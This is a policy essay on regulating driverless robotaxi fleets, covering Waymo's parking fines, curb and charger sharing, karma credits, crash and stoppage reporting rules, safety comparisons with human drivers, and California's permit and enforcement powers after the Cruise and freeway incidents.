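### Are parking fines just another price?

Waymo's cars got 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024 and 4,178 in 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). They got another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, or about 145 a week, up from 80 a week in 2025. Tickets seem to have grown faster than Waymo's Bay Area fleet, which went from more than 800 cars to more than 1,200 in about a year.

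The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 each. At the 2026 rate, they average about $2 per car per day across all 1,200 cars. A company could treat that as a low price for parking. Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from the violations, and some tickets probably come from picking up passengers on streets with nowhere legal to stop. Still, a fine that doesn't rise with repeated violations gives the operator of a large fleet little reason to reduce them.

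Parking tickets don't measure double parking very well. *Waymo’s Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco* (Dnistran, 2025) counts 124 tickets for obstructing traffic in 2024. A Washington Post article quoted on Slashdot reports that Waymos blocking or hitting transit vehicles delayed the city's transit service by a total of 2 hours and 12 minutes that year. That is a small delay for a whole transit system, but it predates most of the fleet's growth. Neither figure includes short stops that nobody tickets or logs.

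More loading space would help, and so would sharing it. Suppose a pick-up zone has three spaces, cars stop for two minutes on average, and 45 an hour arrive at random. Each space is occupied only about half the time, yet 13% of cars find all three taken and have to double-park or go around. If two companies with separate zones like this shared all six spaces, only about 5% of cars would find them full. Leaving aside who pays for the space, this is a strong argument against reserving it for one operator.

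If a car could reserve a space, it could slow down and arrive when the space is free. The city would need to charge for unused bookings, or operators would book every space just in case.

### Charging lots and their neighbors

Chargers have the same problem, because operators who worry about finding one free have a reason to plug in early and leave full cars connected, which makes the shortage worse. A reservation system like Open-RMF's for warehouse robots could assign the chargers, and a fee for staying after the battery is full would give operators a reason to move their cars, which robotaxis can do without a driver. Sharing chargers also reduces waiting, as sharing curbs does, but an operator may reasonably want its own depot to clean and repair its cars.

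The best-known charging dispute is between Waymo and its neighbors, not between competing fleets. Residents near two lots that Waymo uses on Broadway in Santa Monica complained for more than a year about noise and lights. On 27 July 2026, a judge barred the lots from operating between 11 pm and 6 am while the city's nuisance case went to trial. *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations* (Casuso, 2026) reports that the judge found the parties had tried to reduce the disturbance but had not reduced it enough.

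Waymo appealed that week (*Waymo Appeals Overnight Recharging Ban in Santa Monica*, 2026). By mid-September, a California court had overturned the order (Hall, *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, 2026). Overnight charging could resume, but the nuisance case continues.

Quieter equipment and better screening around charging lots could settle some disputes with neighbors. If a lot closes at night and 100 cars each have to charge 5 miles farther away, the round trips add 1,000 empty miles a night. Residents who want to sleep still have a good case. A city could avoid some of these disputes by zoning land for depots close to where people take rides but away from homes.

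### Caps, fees and permits

There are several ways to ration the space. Each requires someone to measure something, and each gives operators a way around it.

| Method | What someone must measure | Who gains most | How an operator could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on fleet size | Cars in service in the area | Bus riders, and operators that already hold places | Claim places early; bring in cars registered elsewhere |
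| Fee for empty driving | Minutes or miles without a passenger | Bus riders and the city treasury | Carry a parcel so that the car counts as occupied |
| Curb price or reservation | Which car stands where, and for how long | People who need to stop briefly | Stop just outside the zone |
| Airport permit | Entries to the airport and time spent there | The airport, and travelers if queues shrink | Wait on residential streets nearby |
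| Karma credits | Every user's identity, bids and balance | People with little money and an occasional urgent trip | Open extra accounts; earn credit with empty cars |

**Caps** on fleet size are the easiest to check. After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new permits, which kept robotaxi companies from adding any vehicles to their fleets, Gioino reports. San Francisco couldn't do this, because the state decides how many robotaxis may operate. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes permits in stages, with reports on monthly miles, unplanned stops and vehicle retrievals. Tying fleet growth to performance in this way seems better than setting a fixed cap.

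A cap on cars doesn't limit miles, though, and in the third quarter of 2026 miles rose while rides fell. In 2019 New York tried to limit empty driving directly, with a rule that app-hailed cars could be without a passenger for no more than 31% of their time in the busiest part of Manhattan. Uber sued, and a judge struck the rule down that December as arbitrary. A robotaxi operator could meet such a limit more easily than Uber because it controls where every car goes, but it might do so by parking idle cars just outside the boundary.

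**Fees** let operators decide which trips are worth the road space, but most existing fees don't charge for empty miles. New York's congestion charge, which began in January 2025, adds $1.50 to an app-hailed trip that enters or stays in the charging zone, no matter how far the car drove empty to get there. San Francisco taxes fares, which also leaves out empty miles. A fee of 10 cents per empty mile would have added about 28 cents to the average Waymo ride in California in the second quarter of 2026 and 39 cents in the third. Such a fee would also make outlying districts more expensive to serve, because cars come back from them empty, so a city that wants service there should charge less for empty miles outside the center.

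The fee should cover the drive to a pick-up as well as waiting time. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the fee on some miles by assigning each car a distant passenger early. Hyland's interview with Hubbard also mentions privately owned driverless cars, which could circle just as easily while their owners shop. A fee on robotaxis alone would not cover them.

**Curb prices** already vary with demand in San Francisco, where the city raises meter rates on full blocks and lowers them on empty ones. Kucera suggests charging robotaxis the same way, and thinks a modest fee would cost operators less than driving empty. Fleisher reports that New York created an Office of Curb Management in 2026 and is weighing meters, residential permits and dynamic pricing.

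**Airports** are the simplest case because one authority owns the land and can count cars at the entrance. Waymo, which was authorized to serve five California airports in January 2026, including San Francisco and San Jose, told the state that month that permits and contracts with the airports usually govern its service there, and that regulators should leave such matters to them. An airport can charge cars for each visit and limit how many wait, much as a warehouse owner can close an aisle. But it has no reason to manage traffic on the streets outside, where the surplus cars would go.

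### Karma credits

Auctioning places at an intersection gets people to reveal how urgent their trips are, but it favors those with more money. Karma credits are an attempt to get the same information without using money. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) defines the mechanism. Everyone starts with the same number of credits and bids them for a scarce resource. The highest bidders get the resource, and the system redistributes the credits they spend.

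Suppose four robotaxi passengers want the only available space outside a station. Each has 10 credits to bid with. The winner pays their bid, and the system splits the payment equally among all four.

| Passenger | Credits before | Bid | Result | Credits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, late for a train | 10 | 6 | Gets the space, pays 6, receives 1.5 | 5.5 |
| B, in a mild hurry | 10 | 3 | Waits, receives 1.5 | 11.5 |
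| C, early | 10 | 1 | Waits, receives 1.5 | 11.5 |
| D, early | 10 | 0 | Waits, receives 1.5 | 11.5 |

The four still hold 40 credits in total, an average of 10 each. If they meet again, A can bid at most 5.5, so any of the others can outbid A. B has a reason to save some credits on a mildly urgent trip, because they will be worth more to B on a day when B is late. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) argues that karma can therefore do more than simple turn-taking, which ignores urgency.

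In an invented example, two travelers repeatedly want the same space. One trip in five is urgent, and waiting then causes 5 units of inconvenience instead of 1. The richer traveler will pay $6 to avoid each unit and the poorer one $1, so the richer one wins every money auction, even when only the poorer one's trip is urgent.

| Rule | Average cost to richer traveler | Average cost to poorer traveler | Total |
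|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Money auction | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Karma, at best | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.16 |

The money auction does no better overall than a coin toss and puts the whole burden on one person. The karma figure holds only if the traveler in more of a hurry always wins. In practice it would be higher, because someone with several urgent trips in a row would run out of credits. If the two travelers had the same income, the money auction would also reach 1.16, not counting the payments.

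*CARMA* (2022) models more realistic traffic, in which commuters with different incomes must all pass through one bottleneck. It compares karma with ordinary tolls and tradable credits. Karma reduced congestion about as efficiently as tradable credits and was fairer than both alternatives because nobody could buy priority. Redistributing the credits unevenly could reduce congestion further. According to the paper, however, bidding with karma is hard to implement and less intuitive for commuters, which may be the bigger obstacle.

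Another difficulty is that if each car has an account, a fleet operator can have its empty cars bid nothing, collect credits whenever they wait, and spend the credits on cars with passengers. It makes sense for empty cars to wait, but the operator would earn more credits by putting more of them on the street. It would be better to give credits only to passengers. The system would then have to verify that each passenger is a real person with only one account, which raises privacy problems.

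### Data that a city can check

California publishes Waymo's monthly totals but redacts most of the detail, so outsiders can't tell which streets the empty cars use. A city that wants to charge by place and time needs much more detailed data.

The Mobility Data Specification, the format that covers scooters and delivery robots, can also carry this data, since version 2.0 extended it to taxis. Los Angeles created the format in 2018, and a nonprofit, the Open Mobility Foundation, now maintains it. It carries the city's rules, which can include caps and fees, and reports from the operator's software on each vehicle's location and status. The statuses include available, reserved and on a trip, which roughly match California's three periods. A related format, the Curb Data Specification, describes each stretch of curb, including its hours and prices, and records who stops there.

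Suppose a city charges 5 cents a minute for an empty robotaxi downtown. A car drops off a passenger at 5:00 pm, accepts a request at 5:12, and picks up the next passenger at 5:18. The operator owes 90 cents for the 18 minutes. If the car spent the first ten minutes in a paid curb space, the city could charge the meter rate for that time and 40 cents for the other eight minutes. If every operator reports trips in the same format, the city can apply the same calculation to all of them. Cameras at a few intersections could help the city catch operators that report empty cars as occupied.

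These records can also reveal where people go. When Los Angeles demanded detailed scooter locations, Uber's subsidiary Jump refused to provide them on the city's terms and lost its permit in 2019. A scooter rider then sued the city over privacy, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022. A compromise is easier with robotaxis, because a city that wants to ration road space mainly needs details about empty cars. It could collect exact records of empty driving and only totals for passenger trips. Even then, an empty drive begins where one passenger got out and ends where another got in, so the operator should round both locations to the nearest block before sending them.

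## What do crash and stoppage records show?

Robotaxi operators in the United States have to report far more about their crashes than about the streets their cars block. The crash records are good enough to show that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The records of blocked streets are newer and less complete, and Waymo claims confidentiality over some of them.

### The federal crash order

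Since 2021 NHTSA has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

| What happened | When the operator must report it |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, a vehicle hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment or a tow | Within five days of learning of it |
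| Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if another vehicle hit the robotaxi | Never |
| The robotaxi blocked a street, but nothing hit anything | Never |

A robotaxi can be part of a reportable crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

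The previous version set a one-day deadline for the worst crashes and required a report of every crash, however slight. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline kept companies' staff on call through weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. The change is reasonable for an agency that uses the reports to look for defects. But it complicates comparisons between years, because a drop in reports after June 2025 could come from the looser rule.

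The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the federal file gives numbers of crashes but no rates.

### Two ways to count a stopped car in California

California's utilities commission collects quarterly data on stoppage events, which are the stops of at least two minutes that Waymo had to count after the blackout. A stop counts even if the car needs only advice from a remote assistant. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) instead counts vehicle immobilizations, which are stops in an active lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, either on the scene or remotely.

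Counts of stoppage events and immobilizations can differ widely. Of the 1,593 stoppage events in the San Francisco blackout, at most about 60 would have counted as immobilizations, because in the rest the car drove on by itself. The actual number would have been lower, because Waymo's retrievals included cars parked out of the flow of traffic.

Immobilization reports are part of the DMV's April 2026 rules, which abolished disengagement reports. A disengagement was a moment when the automation failed or a test driver took over for safety. Disengagements were a poor measure because a company with nervous test drivers looked worse than one with complacent drivers. The reports also covered only cars on testing permits, so a company could stop counting disengagements once it entered full commercial service.

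Until the new rules, the DMV had learned of immobilizations only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. Each report must now include:

- the road's speed limit
- how many minutes the car stood there before a human drove it
- what the company tried before resorting to a human driver
- whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or first responder
- whether it interfered with the scene of an emergency
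- whether it stopped on rail tracks
- whether several cars of the same manufacturer were immobilized at once

Companies must also report their total miles and each time a test driver took over because of a system failure. Cars without a test driver have no such takeovers to report. Commercial fleets as well as test cars must now report crashes, and California will keep requiring these reports even if the federal government stops.

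Companies must report hard braking only for cars on testing permits, even though commercial fleets drive among far more people and the most common robotaxi crash is another driver running into the back of the car. The company must file a report when a car loses at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The report gives the place and the type of object that triggered the braking, which helps distinguish braking for a child from braking for a plastic bag.

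### Delivery robots and warehouse robots

The federal order covers vehicles made primarily for public roads, which excludes warehouse robots and almost certainly sidewalk robots. The West Hollywood collision is in the federal file because Waymo had to report it. If the Serve robot had hit a pedestrian or a Coco robot instead, probably nobody would have had to report it to NHTSA.

Local permits fill part of the gap. Chicago's permit requires reports of injuries, and Miami-Dade's abandoned draft would have also covered property damage, but neither required reports of blocked sidewalks. Where a city has no permit scheme and the state requires no reports, an operator may not have to report anything.

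Warehouse reporting rules cover injuries to workers. An American employer must tell OSHA within eight hours if a worker dies on the job, and within 24 hours if one is hospitalized or loses a limb or an eye. Most employers must also log lesser injuries, and much of the debate over whether robots make warehouses safer relies on those logs. Employers don't have to tell OSHA about a collision between two robots that hurts nobody, or about a deadlock that stops the whole floor. This is mostly fair, because the company that runs the floor pays for the stoppage.

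### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Kusano and other Waymo researchers published the latest peer-reviewed comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

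Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The table shows its rates as approximate numbers of crashes.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
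| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human rate, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Even so, chance can't explain differences of this size.

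Waymo's advantage is much smaller in front-to-rear crashes. It had 88 with an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 for human drivers. These make up nearly half of its injury crashes, and in most of them the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe rear-end crashes of all the American operators from 2021 to 2024. The automated cars ran into another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

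One explanation is that robotaxis follow at a safe distance, and another is that they brake so abruptly that people hit them. Jang found that the automated cars were standing still in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. But the 52% excludes any robotaxi that braked hard and was still rolling when it was hit. Braking reports from commercial fleets could settle this, but California doesn't require them.

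### Adjusting the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven few miles. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so when two human drivers collide, both vehicles go into the human count, because each Waymo in a crash goes into Waymo's count.

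The next step accounts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, they average 3. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5, the average for human drivers with the same mix. Waymo can't make the same correction for time of day because the miles data are annual averages.

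Many crashes also go unreported. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply it to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

*Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), excluded robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. That left 159 of 736 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymos with no human driver, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million miles, the driverless Waymos had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years, as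 Collision Repair Mag reports. The Waymo rate is 68% lower, with a rough interval of 60% to 76% based on chance variation in the 64 crashes.

The results differ a lot between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. If San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, human drivers there would look safer than they are. This problem should affect injury crash counts less, so the true reduction in San Francisco is probably well above 35%.

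### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote most of these studies, and Waymo has an interest in the result. The IIHS study addresses this concern well because it also found a large reduction, though it had to rely on Waymo's own mileage count. Waymo also lets anyone download the mileage data and the list of crashes behind its figures.

The companies' descriptions of their crashes deserve more suspicion. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other based on these descriptions. In 26 cases the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their accounts. Some descriptions also omitted airbag deployments, which led Jang's method to class 18% of the crashes with a deployment as too minor for the police.

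Quartz (2026) reports a different concern, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The benchmark is drawn from the same areas, so the comparison is fair for those roads. The comparison provides no evidence about snow or about freeways, where Waymo cars have driven into closed work zones.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. At roughly the American average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be involved in about three deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would still have one or none about a fifth of the time, by chance. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough and reports deaths together with serious injuries. That is a sensible substitute, but it assumes that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths.

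Streetsblog USA objects that the average human driver is too low a bar because people sometimes drive drunk or while looking at a phone. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo also used a higher bar, people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than that group and 92% fewer than drivers in general. However, drivers of newer cars can also be drunk or distracted. The average driver is the right comparison for the effect on today's roads, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber would want figures for professional drivers, which Waymo says are not publicly available.

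Empty cars also complicate the figures, because they have no passengers who could be hurt. Jang found that 52% of crashes in driverless operation involved a car with no passenger, and estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity between automated and human crashes. Waymo makes the strong counterargument that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

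Empty driving does weaken the safety case in another way, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry nobody. If the share is 48%, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles becomes about 1.29 per million miles with a passenger. The rate for private cars stays at 3.77, since they always carry at least a driver. The reduction per mile with someone in the car is still large, at about 66% instead of 82%.

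### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

No comparable rates exist for other operators. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox from 2021 to 2024, but neither company published its driverless miles, so their crash rates can't be calculated. Tesla filed four more crash reports in mid-2026, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Tesla classed one of the four as a remote-operator collision, which means a human may have been steering. The count of four also means little without the number of miles driven.

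California's new mileage reports should make it possible to calculate per-mile rates for every company that drives there, if the DMV publishes them. The federal order covers only crashes in the United States, and there seems to be no public record of individual crashes involving the much larger fleets that Chinese companies run in China.

Even the federal data can be misleading, because companies record the driver of an empty car differently. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that counting only crashes marked "none" gives 455 for Waymo and one for all the other companies combined. Tow records are also easy to misread, because operators send a truck for any car that can't restart its trip, damaged or not. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, and in 159 the other vehicle did.

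### Few crashes and one blocked city

A fleet with a very low crash rate can still block traffic across a city. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, or 43.8 million miles a year in total, and it has Waymo's rate of injury crashes. Suppose also that its cars make 800 stops of 30 minutes each over the year. The crash rate would be the same whether those stops were spread through the year or all happened on one evening.

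| | Scattered stops | All on one evening |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes in the year | 29 | 29 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Long stops per million miles | 18 | 18 |
| Most cars standing at once | 2 or 3 | 800 |

Human drivers would have about 165 injury crashes over the same distance, so the fleet is much safer in both columns. Scattered stops amount to about two a day across the city, and few people notice them, but when the stops all come at once, buses and ambulances can't get through. The crash rate and the number of stops per mile are the same in both cases, because a yearly average doesn't show when the stops happened.

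Waymo says its crash rate includes collisions in which people run into its stopped cars. But if a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits someone else, Waymo's comparison leaves the crash out because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data treat human drivers the same way. Crash data also leave out a 40-minute delay to an ambulance, unless there is a collision.

Existing measures can capture most of this harm. The immobilization report's question about several cars at once distinguishes the two columns, and its questions about minutes and emergency vehicles show how serious each stop was. These questions would work well for a failure like Cruise's in 2022, if staff had to collect the cars, but they would miss most of the stops during the San Francisco blackout. The best existing record for that kind of failure is the commission's count of stoppage events, provided that each event has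 a time, a place and a duration.

### Should the public see the records?

Under the federal order, companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA publishes everything else because police reports and other databases already make similar details public. The descriptions matter most to outsiders. They are biased, but Jang could not have classified the crashes without them.

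Stoppage data are harder to get. When Waymo gave the commission its blackout figures in January 2026, it said it still claimed confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

There are fair reasons for some secrecy about stops. A competitor could use a map of them to work out which intersections give Waymo's software trouble, though Waymo weakens this argument by already publishing the day and place of its crashes and a map of where its cars drive. Raw totals are also easy to misread. Some accounts of the blackout mistook the number of stops for the number of cars, but publishing both counts would have prevented that mistake.

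The time, block and duration of each stop should therefore be public, perhaps after a delay of a few months. A city can tell from these details whether robotaxis keep blocking the same bus lane, without needing the software version or a passenger's route.

A company will voluntarily publish results that reflect well on it, as Waymo has done with its crash data. An operator has less reason to publish its stoppages, because doing so gives critics numbers to use against it while its competitors keep theirs private. Waymo would find disclosure much easier to accept if Tesla and Zoox had to disclose the same data on the same day.

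## Who licenses a driverless fleet, and what happens when it breaks the rules?

Only a government can order Waymo, Tesla and Zoox to publish the same data. In the United States, three levels of government share power over robotaxis. The table shows how they divide it in California.

| | What it controls | What it can do about a bad fleet |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (federal) | Vehicle design and safety defects | Investigate, and order a recall if the company doesn't start one |
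| Department of Motor Vehicles (state) | Permission to test and run driverless cars on public roads | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |
| Public Utilities Commission (state) | Permission to carry passengers | Suspend or revoke the carrier's permit |
| City or county | Curbs, local signs, parking and police | Ticket parked cars, direct traffic and complain to the state |

A manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets the federal standards. NHTSA doesn't license cars or test them before sale, but it checks samples and investigates problems afterward. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, not how well a car drives itself. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car, such as Waymo's Jaguar, can therefore meet them all even if its software runs red lights. A car with no steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify because some standards assume a human driver.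 Its maker can ask for an exemption, but the law limits an exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year.

NHTSA has now proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*), and its head said it would "absolutely" consider the same for steering wheels (Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026)). In July 2026 the administration was also responding to driverless-car mishaps by developing requirements for how the cars behave on the road (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)).

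Federal rules on driving behavior could take power away from the states. Once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep only an identical standard for it. No federal standard covers how a driverless car should respond to a closed lane, so California can set its own conditions. If NHTSA wrote a weak standard, California might have to accept it, though the state would probably argue that it was licensing a company's operations rather than regulating the vehicle.

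Congress has been trying to settle how federal and state governments divide authority over automated vehicles since 2017, when the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act, which then lapsed in the Senate. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would raise the limit on exemptions from federal vehicle safety standards to 90,000 vehicles a year, require companies to argue in writing that their cars are safe, and stop states from setting their own performance rules for automated driving. A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February 2026, but it does not seem to have become law by early December.

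### Why San Francisco can't license the cars it has to clear

California treats a robotaxi company as a charter-party carrier, the category that covers limousines and other prearranged rides. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses these carriers statewide, whereas cities license taxis. The commission's rules on carrying passengers build on the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits for the cars, as CPUC (2026) explains in a letter approving a Waymo filing, and a company needs approval from both agencies. When the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, Waymo still needed the commission's approval to open in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

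A California city may not write its own rules on matters the state's Vehicle Code covers unless the code expressly allows it. San Francisco, for example, can ticket a Waymo for stopping in a bus zone, but it can't require the company to keep more remote assistants on duty as a condition of using its streets.

The city has had to ask others to act. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, the city's county transportation authority asked the commission in January 2023 to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout San Francisco, citing 911 calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for anything from minutes to hours. The commission approved citywide service that August. During the blackout of December 2025, Mayor Daniel Lurie personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company remove its cars. By July 2026, after the Independence Day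 traffic jam, the city was taking its complaints to the federal government (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

### Earning a permit in California

Under the rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, a company has to earn its permits in stages. For an ordinary car, it must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 with nobody at the wheel before it can apply to run a commercial service. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, 100,000 of them in California. The earlier rules set no mileage requirement for moving from one permit to the next.

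The 50,000-mile requirement is low. At the human drivers' rate given in the previous section, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A car ten times as dangerous would average about 1.9, but would still have none about 15% of the time. Waymo's fleet now covers 50,000 miles in California in under four hours. The requirement should reveal faults that appear every day, but it doesn't help find faults that appear once in a million miles.

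Much therefore depends on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough for the roads and conditions in the application. To support a claim that the car stays out of closed lanes, for example, the applicant would list the ways the car could fail, such as missing a sign or misreading a row of cones, and give test results for each.

The California DMV chose not to prescribe a standard for safety cases because, it says, no single standard covers automated driving. Companies must describe how their evidence supports the case but need not submit all of it, since the evidence can be extensive and highly technical. Both choices are practical, but they leave officials judging a company's summary of its own tests. The department can still request more information about particular incidents, and companies must renew their testing permits every two years.

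### What happens after a violation

Once a company has its permit, the DMV can now respond to bad driving in several ways short of shutting the service down.

| Response | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Notice of AV Noncompliance | A police officer reports a moving violation, with no set penalty |
| Request for information | The company must answer questions about an incident, and can face further action if it doesn't |
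| Operational restriction | A smaller fleet, a smaller area, fewer types of road, shorter hours, limits in bad weather, or a person in the car |
| Suspension | The company stops using the permit until the department reinstates it |
| Revocation | The company loses the permit |

When a driverless car makes an illegal turn, the police have no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer can instead issue a notice that records the alleged violation, the license plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the driving presented a clear danger to others. The DMV can ask for video and for records of the car's speed, braking and steering.

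The company accused of a violation is responsible for passing the notice on to the DMV. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly committee found it unclear how they could check that a notice had arrived. It also found no specified penalties. Waymo pays about $115 for a badly parked car in San Francisco, but it may pay nothing when one of its cars runs a red light. The police should send the notice directly to the DMV and give the company a copy.

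The notices could still be useful as evidence. Twenty notices to Waymos for the same illegal turn would probably point to a fault in their shared software, and the department could then restrict the fleet. It would need to compare companies by notices per mile driven, because otherwise the largest company would tend to look the worst.

### Cruise and the all-or-nothing penalty

In August 2023, days after the utilities commission let Cruise expand to round-the-clock commercial service, the company's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and were involved in a crash with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal sanctions were suspension and revocation. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

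On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the right thing for a stopped car to do, so any rule about where cars stop needs an exception for when a person is trapped underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise never regained the permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

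A penalty that severe can deter less than a milder one if regulators hesitate to use it. Suppose a company's cars have a fault that makes them block ambulances, and repairing it would cost $1 million. A suspension would cost the company $100 million, but if the regulator would order one in only 1 of 200 such cases, the average penalty is $500,000, and the company saves money by leaving the fault alone. A limit on fleet size might cost only $5million, but if the regulator would impose it half the time, the average penalty is $2.5 million and the company makes the repair. These numbers are invented, but the example fits August 2023 fairly well, when the department had strong powers but asked for voluntary action instead.

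Suspension is still appropriate when a company hides part of a crash, because a regulator that relies on companies to summarize their own evidence can't work with a company that does this.

### The freeway case

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 tested both the federal recall system and California's new powers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
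| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software in all of them |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides resume, starting in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 |
| 6 November | Another tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
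| 11 November | The DMV's order barring driverless Waymos from all California freeways takes effect |

The first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed before it had a remedy, gives two possible causes. Some cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped.

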